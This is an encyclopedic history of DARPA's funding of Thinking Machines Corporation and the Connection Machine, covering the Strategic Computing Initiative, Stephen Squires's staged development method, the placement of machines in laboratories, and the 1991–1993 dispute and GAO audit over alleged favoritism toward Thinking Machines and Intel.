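# DARPA's funding of Thinking Machines Corporation and the dispute over favoritism

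## What DARPA paid for, 1981–1993

Thinking Machines Corporation, founded in Massachusetts in 1983, made the Connection Machine, a computer that its inventor, Danny Hillis, designed for artificial intelligence. It was a massively parallel computer, which means that it split a problem among thousands of very simple processors that all worked at once. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, helped pay for the machine's development, bought copies of it and arranged sales to other government-funded laboratories. From 1991, rival manufacturers and researchers complained that DARPA was favoring two companies, Thinking Machines and Intel, and in 1993 congressional auditors largely agreed. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994 and afterwards continued only as a small software business.

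The US government set up DARPA in 1958. DARPA says its purpose is to keep American forces technologically superior by backing high-payoff, often high-risk projects. Its managers choose the projects and pay universities and companies to carry them out. It began funding computing research in 1962, and that work produced the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The agency was officially called ARPA before 1972 and again from March 1993 to 1996, so some documents from the dispute use the shorter name.

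### Why DARPA wanted a new kind of computer

Most of DARPA's money for Thinking Machines came from its Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, put the program's cost at $1,000,417,775.68. The program aimed to develop machine intelligence for military use, and DARPA promised Congress three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a battle.

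Several things made this possible in 1983. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, computer design and AI software were ready for large advances, and that advancing them together might produce intelligent machines. President Reagan was raising military spending, and Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a government program to take the lead in advanced computing through AI. Many in Congress found the project more alarming than the Soviet Union, according to Roland and Shiman, and American computer scientists saw it as both a threat and a way to get more funding.

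Kahn estimated that intelligent software would need about a thousand times more computing power to run in real time. A self-driving vehicle, for example, has to interpret an image of the road before it reaches the next bend. He did not expect existing supercomputers to supply that power. These were vector machines, such as those built by Cray Research, with a few very fast processors that handled lists of numbers as if on an assembly line. They were good at arithmetic, but AI programs of the time mostly searched and matched symbols. Kahn and others at DARPA also thought that vector machines were nearing a physical limit, since faster circuits gave off more heat. Cray had to fill the inside of its Cray-2 with liquid coolant.

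That left three options: better chips, better software, or a different arrangement of the computer itself. Kahn thought the third was the most promising, and in practice it meant parallel processing. The argument persuaded a lot of people in 1983, but his fear of a limit turned out to be premature. The makers of conventional supercomputers kept improving their products throughout the 1980s.

### How the Connection Machine worked

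Hillis had come to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1978 to study the brain, and soon moved to the AI Laboratory under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. In 1981, while still a graduate student, he proposed a computer in which every small piece of memory had its own processor. An ordinary computer keeps its data in memory and sends the items, one after another, through a separate processor. By the 1980s, moving the data took more time than calculating with it. The delay was especially a problem for AI, because researchers wanted to store knowledge as a huge web of linked facts, which the computer had to search to answer a question.

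A full-sized Connection Machine of the first model had 65,536 processors, enough to assign one to each pixel of a black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high. Each processor stored its pixel's brightness as a number in its own memory. The user's program ran on an ordinary computer attached to the machine, called the "front end," which broadcast each instruction to all the processors at once. To smooth a grainy image, each processor fetched its neighbors' values, added them to its own, and divided by the number of values. The machine went through these steps once for the whole image, while an ordinary computer had to repeat them for every pixel. Each processor was slow, since it worked on a single bit at a time, so the gain in speed came entirely from having so many of them. Any processor could also send a message to any other through a switching network, which allowed Hillis to lay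 out a web of facts as easily as a grid of pixels.

The design required every processor to carry out the same instruction at the same moment, so it offered little benefit for problems that could not be divided into thousands of identical steps.

Most of these ideas already existed. A British company, ICL, was selling a machine with 4,096 simple processors. Hillis added scale. He proposed a prototype with more than 128,000 processors and hoped eventually to reach a few million.

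### The development contracts

DARPA began to fund a prototype in the fall of 1981, through the AI Laboratory at MIT. Hillis promised 128,000 processors by the end of 1983, and DARPA seems to have expected a million. DARPA's funding in 1983 was $250,000, too little to build even half of what Hillis had promised, because a new custom chip is expensive in its first batches, when many of the chips are faulty. That June, Hillis founded Thinking Machines with Sheryl Handler, who ran an economic consulting firm. Minsky encouraged them and seems to have had the idea of a company halfway between a university and industry that would build and sell the machine.

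Thinking Machines won its first contract by answering a request for information that DARPA did not expect to lead to any contracts. Stephen Squires, a programmer from the National Security Agency, had joined DARPA in August 1983 and was soon running the part of Strategic Computing that dealt with computer design. On February 3, 1984, he published a notice in the *Commerce Business Daily*, the government's bulletin for contractors, asking who could build parallel computers for the program and how they would do it. Ninety-two organizations answered, two-thirds of them companies, but only Thinking Machines received a contract. Squires later recalled that he took the company's proposal home and stayed up all night reading it.

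About forty of the other answers also looked promising, but their senders had to enter a second, formal competition. DARPA did not choose its six main industrial contractors from it until March 1985, when Thinking Machines was two months away from a working prototype. Other projects also started early, without waiting for Squires's notice. DARPA approved a parallel computer from another Massachusetts company, Bolt, Beranek & Newman, in August 1983, and work at Carnegie Mellon University began that October.

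The contract gave Thinking Machines $3 million over two years for a prototype with 16,000 processors, and DARPA took an option to pay another $1.65 million for a version with 64,000. (Both counts are the commonly used round numbers; the exact count for the larger machine is 65,536.) The company then used the award to persuade private investors to put in $16 million, more than three times DARPA's offer including the option.

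DARPA required Thinking Machines to add a second set of connections so that distant processors could communicate faster and the machine could handle more than AI problems. It also required the simplest type of processor and ruled out floating-point capability, which scientific calculation needs to handle very large and very small numbers. DARPA wanted to keep the cost down and test one idea at a time. Though it did not say so, it also did not want Cray and the other supercomputer makers to think it was paying for a competitor.

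Much of this story rests on Squires's memory. He did not let Roland and Shiman tape their interviews with him, and the original paperwork for the 1984 contract was missing from DARPA's file when they looked for it.

Thinking Machines finished the small prototype on May 15, 1985, six weeks early. DARPA officials came to try it out and took up the option at once. The company completed the large version by the end of the year, again ahead of schedule, and put the machine on sale as the CM-1 in the spring of 1986.

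At the beginning of 1986 DARPA agreed to spend another $3.8 million over two years, this time on making the machine useful. The money covered four projects:

- better software for writing programs;
- workshops and teaching materials for users;
- a way to run the machine as a server that people could reach over a network;
- a storage system that could read from many disks in parallel.

The last of these became the "data vault", a cabinet of 42 ordinary disks that worked together. Thinking Machines took the idea from a Columbia University project that DARPA was also funding and later canceled. The rules allowed this, because every Strategic Computing contractor had to let the others use what it developed with the program's money. None of these sums was large by the standards of the program, in which DARPA allotted about $85 million to new computer designs for fiscal years 1985 through 1987.

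The next model, the CM-2, had the floating-point arithmetic that DARPA had kept out of the first, and it could run programs in Fortran, the standard language of scientific computing. It probably dates from the summer of 1987, the date Roland and Shiman give. Gilliam, who writes histories of DARPA projects, dates it to April 1986, but the CM-1 had only just gone on sale then. The CM-2 began the machine's shift from AI to science, and DARPA was moving in the same direction. In the fall of 1987 Squires began to plan for computers that could perform a trillion operations per second, mostly for scientific and engineering problems such as the design of aircraft and circuits. The plan grew into DARPA's High Performance Computing program, which succeeded Strategic Computing in hardware and was part of a federal initiative that started in fiscal year 1992.

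The value of the contract that led to the last model, the CM-5, is the hardest to establish. Roland and Shiman, citing a DARPA briefing of March 1990, give $2.24 million for a prototype capable of 100 billion operations per second in 1992, on a design that could be scaled up to a trillion. Gilliam gives $12 million and describes it as an initial contract under the new federal initiative. Neither explains what the figure includes. The work was certainly under way before the initiative had its first budget, because in June 1990 *An Assessment of the Connection Machine* (1990) already listed DARPA-sponsored development at Thinking Machines as one of the likely routes to a trillion calculations per second. The smaller sum could therefore be a first installment under Strategic Computing, and the larger one a later award or a total. DARPA got about $17 million in fiscal year 1991 to start its part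 of the initiative early, but this was spread over 41 projects, so a later award that year was possible but unlikely to have reached $12 million. Without the contract, DARPA's spending on the CM-5's development can only be given as a range.

### How DARPA placed machines in laboratories

Money reached the company both through the development contracts and through placement, DARPA's practice of getting a new machine into a laboratory, regardless of who paid for it. The fullest account of placement is *High Performance Computing* (1993), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examined federal programs for Congress.

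When DARPA paid a company to design a computer, it negotiated options that let the government buy a certain number of early copies at a discount. DARPA had no laboratories of its own to test them in, so a laboratory that wanted a machine sent DARPA a proposal or took part in a joint project between DARPA and another agency. DARPA then bought the machine under its own fast procedures. Researchers told GAO that an ordinary government purchase of a large computer could take two or three years, by which time the manufacturers would have moved on to the next generation. Either DARPA or the recipient paid for the machine, and the recipient often paid to run and maintain it. In return, users were supposed to tell the designers what worked and what did not when they applied the machines to real problems.

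GAO lists 24 Connection Machines that DARPA placed in this way between 1986 and January 1993: four CM-1s, seventeen CM-2s and three CM-5s. They went to military laboratories such as the Naval Research Laboratory, to defense contractors such as Lockheed, to universities including Syracuse, Maryland and Harvard, and to civilian centers such as the National Center for Atmospheric Research. One CM-5 went to DARPA itself. The CM-1s and CM-2s each had at most 16,000 processors on delivery, a quarter of the full size, though several laboratories enlarged theirs later.

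The prices listed by the auditors, who did not add them up, come to about $30.2 million. About $3.9 million of that was for upgrades to machines already in place. The count of 24 does not include these upgrades.

| Who paid | Amount | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $14.4 million | Most of the machines placed from 1986 to 1989 |
| Navy | $7.1 million | $4.8 million toward a CM-5 at the Naval Research Laboratory |
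| NASA | $6.6 million | $4.6 million for a CM-5, $2.0 million for an upgrade |
| Strategic Defense Initiative Organization | $2.1 million | A share of a purchase in May 1988 |
| Total | $30.2 million | |

The last payer in the table was the Pentagon office in charge of Reagan's planned missile defense.

DARPA arranged the purchase of all 24 machines but paid slightly less than half of the money. It is often credited with buying all of them; Roland and Shiman, for instance, write that it purchased at least 24. NASA paid the whole price of its CM-5, and the Navy paid the whole price of a CM-2 for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center. DARPA put $100,000 toward the CM-5 at the Naval Research Laboratory, and the Navy put in $4,833,000. DARPA paid most of the cost in the early years, when the machines were small and new, while other agencies paid for the two most expensive ones at the end.

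The early prices give some idea of the discount. DARPA seems to have bought the first ten machines on the list with two payments, of $2.82 million and $3.35 million, or a little over $600,000 per machine. Gilliam puts the usual price of a CM-1 in 1987 at around $5 million. Most of the difference must be due to size, because the ten were all quarter-size machines or smaller. If his price is for a full machine, DARPA paid a little over half the usual price per processor.

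DARPA spent roughly $25 million to $35 million on Thinking Machines from 1984 to the start of 1993, depending on which price is used for the CM-5 contract. This total includes the development contracts and DARPA's share of the placements. The other agencies paid the company another $15.8 million through purchases that DARPA had arranged.

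## The case for DARPA's support

The people who ran the program defended it as a sound way to develop new computers and regarded the Connection Machine as its best result. Most of the method came from Stephen Squires, the program manager for computer design, who started from an earlier DARPA project that he thought had gone badly wrong.

### The lesson of ILLIAC IV

Before Strategic Computing, DARPA's computing office had run only one major computer development program, the ILLIAC IV. The program began in 1966, with the University of Illinois designing the machine and the Burroughs Corporation building it. The plan called for four quadrants of 64 processors each, which together would perform a billion floating-point operations per second. Construction ended in 1972 with one quadrant. Roland and Shiman report that the price had by then risen from $8 million to $31 million, and that software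 eventually doubled it. The machine was not fully operational until 1975, when it reached about 50 million operations per second, a twentieth of the planned speed. The shortfall was due partly to the three missing quadrants and partly to the processors, which were still running at about a fifth of their intended speed.

Nearly every part of the machine was new, and one failure led to another. Texas Instruments fell a year behind with the logic chips, which were supposed to hold twenty switching circuits each, so the builders used chips with seven instead. The smaller chips took up more room in total, which forced Burroughs to give up the type of memory it had planned. (Gilliam says instead that Burroughs could not get that memory to work, which took another year and $2 million.) The circuit boards had thousands of manufacturing flaws, most of which showed up only once the machine was running.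 Signals between processors arrived late, so the engineers had to halve the clock speed.

Robert Kahn, the head of the computing office, still thought well of the project. After 1975 the ILLIAC IV was the fastest computer for some problems, such as calculating fluid flow. It was also the first to use several technologies that later became standard, including a main memory made entirely of semiconductor chips.

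Squires saw the same history as a warning. He called the project a "pure frontal assault", with so many untried components that a problem with any one could delay the rest. He also objected that DARPA had relied entirely on a single machine. Nobody could know in advance which kind of parallel computer would turn out best, so this would have been unwise even if the engineering had gone well.

### Squires's rules

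Squires's answer to the engineering problem was to use as few new technologies as possible in each project, preferably one, and proven parts for everything else. He called this "gray coding", after a way of writing binary numbers in which only one digit changes at each step (000, 001, 011, 010 and so on). Engineers who build a machine this way know where to look if it fails, and can add another new part to the next machine if it works.

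Gray coding does nothing about the danger of choosing the wrong design, so Squires wanted DARPA to fund several different designs at once and drop the weaker ones as it learned more. He sorted projects into four stages:

1. ideas on paper;
2. simulations and small prototypes;
3. full prototypes that a factory could reproduce;
4. machines ready for sale.

DARPA's support grew as a project advanced from one stage to the next. A project lost its funding if it made no significant progress in a reasonable time, usually two years. To reach the third stage, a university usually had to find a company to build the machine, and the contractors had to supply system software along with the hardware. Squires had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) when its first Cray computers arrived without even an operating system, and he did not want DARPA's users to have the same problem.

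By mid-1986 DARPA was funding 23 projects under this part of Strategic Computing. Eight were full prototypes, eight were simulations or small prototypes, four dealt with software, and three dealt with ways of measuring the performance of parallel computers.

Gray coding is easiest to see in a later project, Intel's Touchstone series. The first Touchstone machine, in March 1989, added input and output to an existing Intel design. The second, that December, had a faster processor, and the third, in 1991, had more processors and a new communications network. Researchers liked the third machine so much that they wanted a larger version. DARPA resisted because it had paid for the machine to test the network. It contributed $9.3 million only after a group of users had raised money themselves.

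### Why the Connection Machine fitted

The Connection Machine's use of 65,536 processors was daring, but almost everything else about its design was conservative. Its one-bit processors were primitive at a time when 8-bit and 16-bit ones were common. Sixteen of them fit on a chip, and Hillis wrote that the manufacturing methods resembled those used for pocket calculators. Because the chips were slow, they gave off little enough heat for the machine to be air-cooled. Users already knew the front-end computer's operating system, and the software decided which processor's memory held each piece of data.

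The custom chip was the largest risk, but Thinking Machines already had a workable design when it applied to DARPA. Hillis then persuaded the agency to install a computer at the chip factory in California, so his engineers could test the chips there before shipping them to Massachusetts.

Thinking Machines finished both prototypes ahead of schedule in 1985, and even the full-sized one took less than two years from DARPA's approval of the contract. The ILLIAC IV took nine years to become fully operational. The two-year figure leaves out Hillis's earlier work on the design at MIT, which he had been doing with DARPA's money since 1981, but even counting from then, the Connection Machine took less than half as long as the ILLIAC IV. Gilliam puts the speed of the CM-1 at 2.5 billion operations per second, about ten times the rate of many commercial supercomputers, but these operations were much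 simpler than the supercomputers' floating-point arithmetic.

Hillis found even this cautious project overwhelming, and later wrote that the company would never have started if it had understood how complicated the work would be. Gilliam convincingly takes the remark as support for gray coding. The engineers were already struggling to wire the boards together and to test thousands of processors at once, and an experimental processor or cooling system would have added to their difficulties.

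### The rival designs

DARPA also paid for machines that worked on quite different principles, and it stopped paying for several of them.

| Machine | Developer | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | Bolt, Beranek & Newman (BBN) | Up to 256 commercial microprocessors sharing one memory | Went on sale; DARPA placed copies |
| Warp | Carnegie Mellon University | A line of processors, each passing its results to the next | Went on sale; Intel developed a successor |
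| DADO and Non-Von | Columbia University | Processors connected like the branches of a tree | DARPA canceled both university projects |
| RP3 | IBM with New York University | 512 processors sharing memory through a switching network | DARPA withdrew; IBM continued alone |
| Monarch | BBN | Up to 65,536 processors sharing memory | DARPA declined to buy more after the first prototype |

The Butterfly was the most mature of these. DARPA had supported it since 1977 and compared the newer machines against it. Nineteen were in use at Strategic Computing sites by March 1986, and BBN had delivered about a hundred in all by January 1989, according to BBN's *The Monarch Parallel Processor Design* (1989).

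Warp went through the stages much as Squires intended. Carnegie Mellon finished a prototype with two processors in June 1985 and had General Electric and Honeywell each build a version with ten. It then took bids from both companies and gave General Electric $2.6 million to make a commercial model. DARPA asked for seven Warps for its own projects before any were finished.

DARPA canceled the projects for different reasons. Squires saw few new ideas in the Columbia machines, especially Non-Von, and the agency ended them after an intense internal debate. It canceled a General Electric project in early 1988 because it overlapped with others. Roland and Shiman found no technical failing in the RP3, but IBM regarded it as a private experiment and refused to make copies for outside researchers. DARPA was so determined to get machines into laboratories that it dropped IBM over the refusal.

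### Why DARPA wanted copies in laboratories

Builders learn little from a prototype that only they use, because outsiders bring problems that the builders did not think of. Outsiders also need access to a machine to write programs for it. GAO accepted this argument in the same audit that criticized DARPA's choice of machines. Without placing machines with outside users, it wrote, the government would have paid for "a laboratory curiosity". GAO also found wide support among researchers for the general idea of placement.

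Laboratories also had to get the machines quickly, and an ordinary federal purchase took two or three years. A laboratory that set out to buy a CM-1 when it went on sale in the spring of 1986 would have received it in the spring of 1988 at the earliest. The CM-2 came out in the summer of 1987, so the company would have finished its next model before the laboratory could report any faults in the CM-1. DARPA's faster procedures removed most of that delay.

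The NSA ran into the same problem with Project THOTH, its attempt to develop a supercomputer a thousand times more powerful than a Cray. The agency took over a year to write down what it wanted and another year to sign some of the contracts. Meanwhile the technology advanced, so the plans went out of date. The NSA ended the project in 1988, before anyone had built the machine. Roland and Shiman use THOTH to show the advantages of Squires's approach. It is only one case, and the NSA set itself a much harder target, but the two years of paperwork are an example of the delay DARPA was trying to avoid.

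Buying computers quickly risks spending money on machines that soon become obsolete. According to an account from the Good Science Project, DARPA spent more than $15 million under a separate program on computers for its AI researchers, mostly on specialized machines that were obsolete within a couple of years.

Gilliam adds that placement was normal practice at DARPA and that the Butterfly and Warp benefited from it too. GAO noted that the agency had also placed machines from BBN and Encore, both of which had left the field by 1993. So Thinking Machines and Intel stood out in the auditors' lists partly because other suppliers had dropped out. This does not settle whether the later Connection Machines still counted as prototypes.

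### How well the defense holds up

The warmest praise came from John Hennessy of Stanford University, an authority on computer design. According to Roland and Shiman, he believed that designers before Strategic Computing kept running into the physical limits of conventional machines, and that Squires led them past those limits through parallelism. The limits were further off than people believed in 1983, so this probably gives Squires too much credit. Still, Fox (1989), in *1989 — The First Year of the Parallel Supercomputer*, surveyed large calculations on several parallel computers, including the CM-2, and concluded that they were performing as well as a supercomputer or better. Fox was a researcher at the California Institute of Technology who used such machines. His survey also covered machines built from the transputer, a British chip, so DARPA cannot take all the credit for these results.

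GAO's verdict is more persuasive because the auditors had no wish to flatter the agency. They wrote that scientists had largely ignored parallel processing before the 1980s and that few manufacturers had offered it. They considered DARPA's support critical to several machines, including the Connection Machine, and said it had largely proved that the approach was feasible. That is a modest claim, though, and Bell (1992), in *Ultracomputers*, argued that Thinking Machines' original design suited only a few very large problems.

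Gilliam defends Squires's method, gray coding, which he thinks worked as Squires hoped for the company's first five or six years. He sees the features missing from the CM-1 as a normal result of building in steps. But he says that changing many parts at once can be worth the risk in a young field, where existing machines fall far short of what is possible. His account of Squires draws heavily on Roland and Shiman, so it is a second interpretation of much the same evidence.

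Monarch is the main difficulty for this defense of DARPA. BBN wanted it to have about as many processors as the Connection Machine, but each would be far more powerful and would run its own stream of instructions. BBN therefore needed new processors, switching chips, memory controllers and circuit boards. The processor design eventually required circuit features of 1.25 microns, finer than DARPA's chip-making service, MOSIS, could yet produce. Roland and Shiman compare this collection of untried parts to the ILLIAC IV, and wonder why Squires would have supported Monarch.

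MOSIS, the chip service, was years late with the finer chips for Monarch, and BBN raised the project's cost by adding floating-point arithmetic, apparently without DARPA's permission. BBN still defended MOSIS. In its presentation notes, *Tentative Agenda for presentation on monarch etc*, it estimated that work it could do for under $10 million might cost five or ten times as much without the service. *Monarch* (Blumenthal, Garvey and Bromley, 1990) was still presenting a plan and a budget for the project on January 23, 1990, so BBN cannot have completely given up on it in 1989, the year Roland and Shiman say it ended.

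Squires said that he settled on his strategy after reviewing the proposals of February 1984. BBN began to design Monarch that year, so if gray coding was already a firm rule, DARPA broke it almost at once. Roland and Shiman suspect that Squires worked out much of the scheme later, from experience, and they call him both the best witness to these events and the most biased. They also point out that he did not start many of the projects. The Butterfly, Warp and the Columbia machines grew out of work that DARPA was funding before he took over.

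This suspicion applies more to some parts of the strategy than to others. The stages were written down by September 1984, when DARPA's formal call for proposals asked applicants to choose among the first three. The early evidence for gray coding is weaker. It is mostly the Connection Machine itself, and Hillis may have chosen simple processors for his own reasons, since he needed so many of them. It is therefore doubtful that DARPA picked Thinking Machines in 1984 by applying a settled rule. Squires may instead have learned partly from the company what the rule should be.

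Even with Monarch, staged funding limited DARPA's losses. DARPA added $385,000 to an original estimate of $4.8 million so that BBN could finish the first prototype, then declined its options on two more copies and a larger version. By contrast, it had let the price of the ILLIAC IV rise by $23 million.

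## The case that DARPA favored two companies

The complaint became public in 1991 through an article in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to a summary published at the time by Tech Monitor, a computer-industry news service, the newspaper reported that DARPA was backing Intel, Thinking Machines and Tera Computer at the expense of five other makers of parallel computers: nCUBE, MasPar, Active Memory Technology, Meiko and BBN. Critics said that a research institute could get a machine sooner, and at a reduced price or free, if it chose a favored company. An institute that chose another company got no such help, they said. Tera was still a long way from shipping its first computer, so the dispute soon narrowed to Intel and Thinking Machines.

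It is unclear which of the five companies had complained and which the newspaper just counted as losers. BBN's inclusion is odd because DARPA had supported both its Butterfly and Monarch. BBN had just left the business when the article came out. The grievance of nCUBE and MasPar is easier to understand, since neither had a DARPA development contract.

Eric Gilliam, the historian of DARPA projects, dates the article to August 1991, while Roland and Shiman say that the complaints surfaced in the spring of 1993. The earlier date fits much better. Active Memory Technology filed for bankruptcy protection in July 1992, according to *The Supercomputer Industry* (1993), a study by Daniel Gilliam, an official of the National Security Agency. (He and Eric Gilliam are different authors.) Congressional auditors were already looking into the complaints by then, and they published their report in the spring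 of 1993.

### Craig Fields and industrial policy

DARPA director Craig Fields had already lost his job in a dispute over helping a chosen company. He took over the agency in July 1989 and the following April put $4 million into Gazelle Microcircuits, a small California company that made chips from gallium arsenide instead of silicon. In return, DARPA could collect royalties on the chips or a profit from the company's first sale of stock.

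Congress had authorized deals of this kind, and NASA had held a similar power for years, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Hi-Tech Short-Circuit* pointed out. But news reports stressed that DARPA's money had saved Gazelle from a Japanese buyer, and critics called the deal industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen companies or industries. Fields had already annoyed the White House by funding work on high-definition displays, which could be used in televisions as well as weapons. His superiors at the Pentagon told him to resign, accept another post or be fired. He soon left to run a research consortium in Texas.

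President George H. W. Bush's economic advisers objected to such deals on principle. They thought investors should decide which companies deserved money and officials would choose badly. Michael Boskin, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, reportedly asked, "potato chips, semiconductor chips, what is the difference?" The federal computing initiative faced the same objection. In January 1990 the agencies planning it agreed to talk about the country's need for faster computers and to avoid the word "competitiveness", which sounded too much like industrial policy. The White House budget office still turned down NASA's request for an extra $20 million. According to Roland and Shiman, the administration did not accept the initiative until its budget for fiscal year 1992, and Bush signed the law authorizing it in December 1991.

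The *Journal* article appeared while the initiative was still before Congress, and it accused DARPA of doing what the administration had feared. Many in Congress had no objection to helping industry, and the day after Fields was removed, eleven members from both parties had demanded his return. But members of Congress could still object if DARPA helped some companies and shut out others, and Congress asked its auditors whether it had done so.

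### The audit of DARPA's placements

The House Armed Services Committee requested the GAO review in its report on the defense bill for fiscal year 1993. GAO did the work from June 1992 to February 1993 and published the results on May 17. Its staff interviewed officials at DARPA and other agencies, researchers at laboratories and universities, and six manufacturers: Intel, Thinking Machines, Cray Research, Kendall Square Research, MasPar and nCUBE. DARPA had $275 million for high-performance computing in fiscal year 1993, about a third of the federal initiative's funding and more than any other agency had.

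GAO's auditors counted 44 Intel systems and 24 Thinking Machines systems that DARPA had placed in laboratories. DARPA had not taken part in any major purchase of new machines from the two companies' current rivals. GAO named three rivals, Kendall Square, nCUBE and MasPar, none of which had a DARPA contract to develop a parallel computer.

These numbers alone are weak evidence of favoritism. DARPA had a good reason to place machines it had paid to develop, because it wanted outside users to test them. The count also overstates Intel's share. Of the 44 Intel systems, 32 were Touchstones, and more than half of those had only eight processors. The listed prices of all the Intel machines and their upgrades total about $26 million, a little less than the total for the 24 Connection Machines.

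GAO's argument was that most of the placements were no longer tests. It had three grounds for this:

- Researchers and manufacturers generally agreed that two or three copies at important sites were enough to test a prototype quickly.
- The later machines were finished products. Intel's first two Touchstones, at NASA's Ames Research Center and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, carried the name of the prototype program. The rest carried Intel's commercial name, iPSC/860, and Intel had built them to production standards. GAO considered the CM-2 and its successor, the CM-200, to be refinements of the CM-1 without any significant change in design.
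- Many laboratories used the machines to find out what parallel computing was good for, and not to find faults in the design. The Naval Ocean Systems Center, for example, had two Intel machines at a center whose main purpose was to explore uses such as anti-submarine warfare.

GAO concluded that DARPA was not justified in limiting the program to its own contractors' machines, because a laboratory trying out parallel computing on submarine detection has no special need for a machine that DARPA helped to design. It might do better with one from MasPar. A wider range of machines would also have produced more varied results at a time when nobody knew which design was best.

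The rule of two or three copies is only a rough one, and some of the manufacturers who supported it were competing with Intel and Thinking Machines. DARPA placed four CM-1s and three CM-5s, which is about what the rule allows, but it also placed seventeen CM-2s. GAO was somewhat unfair to call the CM-2 a mere refinement, since scientists could hardly have tested the Connection Machine for their purposes without the CM-2's new floating-point arithmetic. That would justify a few more copies for testing, but not seventeen.

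### Free machines and faster purchases

According to the audit, DARPA gave some laboratories machines at its own expense and got early copies at a discount. But free machines were less common than the *Journal*'s charge suggests. Other agencies paid for slightly more than half of the Connection Machine purchases and nearly three-quarters of the $21.5 million spent on Touchstones. The National Institutes of Health, for instance, paid $501,117 for a Touchstone in July 1990 and later bought three upgrades.

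Speed was probably the bigger advantage. An agency could use DARPA's fast procedures only if it wanted an Intel or a Thinking Machines computer. The ordinary rules were especially hard on new companies. Daniel Gilliam explains that federal law made it difficult for an agency to buy a supercomputer before the manufacturer had finished making it. To sell one to the Pentagon as a commercial product, a company had to prove "substantial sales to the general public at catalog prices", which it could not do for its first machine. DARPA helped Thinking Machines avoid these rules, but a small company such as MasPar had to deal with them by itself.

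The effect could spread from one laboratory to the next. Researchers who only wanted to use somebody else's machine told GAO that Intel and Thinking Machines computers were much easier to find than any other kind. They would naturally write their programs for those machines. GAO also recommended that DARPA ensure that its choice of research projects did not depend on whether applicants had proposed to use a DARPA-supported computer. It gave no example of this, but the recommendation suggests that the auditors took the possibility seriously.

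DARPA's officials replied that they were already opening up the program. In a notice of January 27, 1992, they had offered to include qualified manufacturers that had no development contract with the agency. GAO answered that a contract under this notice made a company eligible but did not guarantee sales, and that more than a year later DARPA had not placed any machines this way. The officials also mentioned a joint project with the National Science Foundation, in which DARPA had paid to upgrade two Kendall Square computers, at Cornell University and at Oak Ridge. GAO did not accept this as equal to placing new machines, which was consistent with its leaving upgrades out of its totals for Intel and Thinking Machines.

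The notice came about five months after the *Journal* article and before the auditors started work, so DARPA had probably begun to respond to the criticism without waiting for Congress.

GAO did not accuse DARPA of breaking the law, or any official of profiting from the program. It did not try to estimate how many sales the rivals had lost, and it reported the claim that DARPA had "distorted the market" as the opinion of officials, researchers and vendors. GAO also did not say that the Connection Machine was worse than the computers DARPA had passed over, and it complained that too little information had been published to compare them.

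### Secrecy

DARPA published annual reports on Strategic Computing's projects, budgets and results from 1985 to 1988, then stopped. Its officials told GAO that researchers had been using the reports as a guide to what DARPA wanted, and that the agency preferred original proposals. This is a reasonable worry, but ending the reports did not put everyone in the same position, because researchers with DARPA contracts still met the program managers at regular meetings and outsiders had no comparable meeting. Those meetings were DARPA's main way of getting advice on the direction of the program.

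Companies that lost a competition also had trouble learning who had won. DARPA had other agencies negotiate about two-thirds of its contracts, each agency worked at its own pace, and DARPA announced a project only after the contract was signed. It never published a full list of the winners.

GAO traced one competition from beginning to end. On April 1, 1987, DARPA and a Navy command asked for proposals on parallel computing. They received 38, and the government signed fifteen contracts, worth a total of $55.7 million, between June 1987 and September 1988. For most kinds of proposal, a team compared all the entries of that kind, but DARPA officials judged a proposal separately if it covered several kinds of work. Seven of the winners were judged separately, including Intel's Touchstone, which received the largest award, $9.3 million.

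Intel won its contract without a direct comparison with other proposals. There may have been nothing wrong with that, since a proposal to build a whole computer covers several kinds of work and is hard to compare with a proposal for a better chip package. Thinking Machines had also won its first contract, in 1984, outside DARPA's formal competition. A rival that suspected favoritism had little evidence that could have changed its mind. GAO similarly said that better information about the awards could reduce doubts about DARPA's fairness.

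Buyers lacked this information too. The CM-5 was supposed to be much faster than earlier parallel machines, but there were few figures for its performance on real problems. A NASA official who was planning research on parallel computers had heard it called everything from "terrific" to "atrocious", and had seen no numbers to support either opinion. GAO found that it could take a year or more after a machine's introduction for outsiders to get such data.

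DARPA opposed a standard set of test programs for all parallel computers, arguing that the designs differed too much for one set to be fair. It wanted buyers to try out software written for their own field. GAO thought this might help individual buyers, but that someone still had to collect the results and publish them in a form that allowed comparison, so it recommended a public database. DARPA said it was considering one, but denied that it published too little, and pointed to public conferences and the materials from its researchers' meetings. GAO had looked at the meeting materials and found only presentation slides, with no explanation for anyone who had not been there.

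Each of DARPA's explanations is plausible, but together they left the agency unable to show that it had chosen well. Comparative test results would have been the best evidence that the Connection Machine deserved its place in so many laboratories, but DARPA had not collected them.

### Gordon Bell's argument against any choice

GAO wanted DARPA to include more companies, but the computer designer Gordon Bell wanted the government to stop paying for computer design altogether. Bell had led the engineering of Digital Equipment Corporation's minicomputers, and President Bush had given him the National Medal of Technology in 1991. He explained his view in *Gordon Bell Makes His Case* (McCormack, 1993), an interview with a trade newsletter on July 8, 1993, seven weeks after the audit.

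He estimated that DARPA, private investors and government customers had put $350 million to $500 million into Thinking Machines. He called the result a "massive failure" because the company had paid back nothing except payroll taxes. He thought the designers at Thinking Machines and Intel were bright people who had never built a widely used computer, and that taxpayers were paying for their education.

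Bell's main objection was that public money changed what everybody else did. Laboratories looking for a mission would work on anything that came with funding. Scientists who took the money then had a reason to praise the machines, and officials had a reason to believe them. Companies grew larger than their real market could support. He thought that without the government there would have been fewer and better-run companies, and parallel computing would have advanced faster, though he admitted that nobody could test this.

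He proposed giving the money to scientists with problems to solve and letting them buy whatever computer they liked, so that manufacturers would have to compete for their business. He would rather have paid for eight machines with 128 processors each than for one with a thousand, because more students and researchers could then learn to use them.

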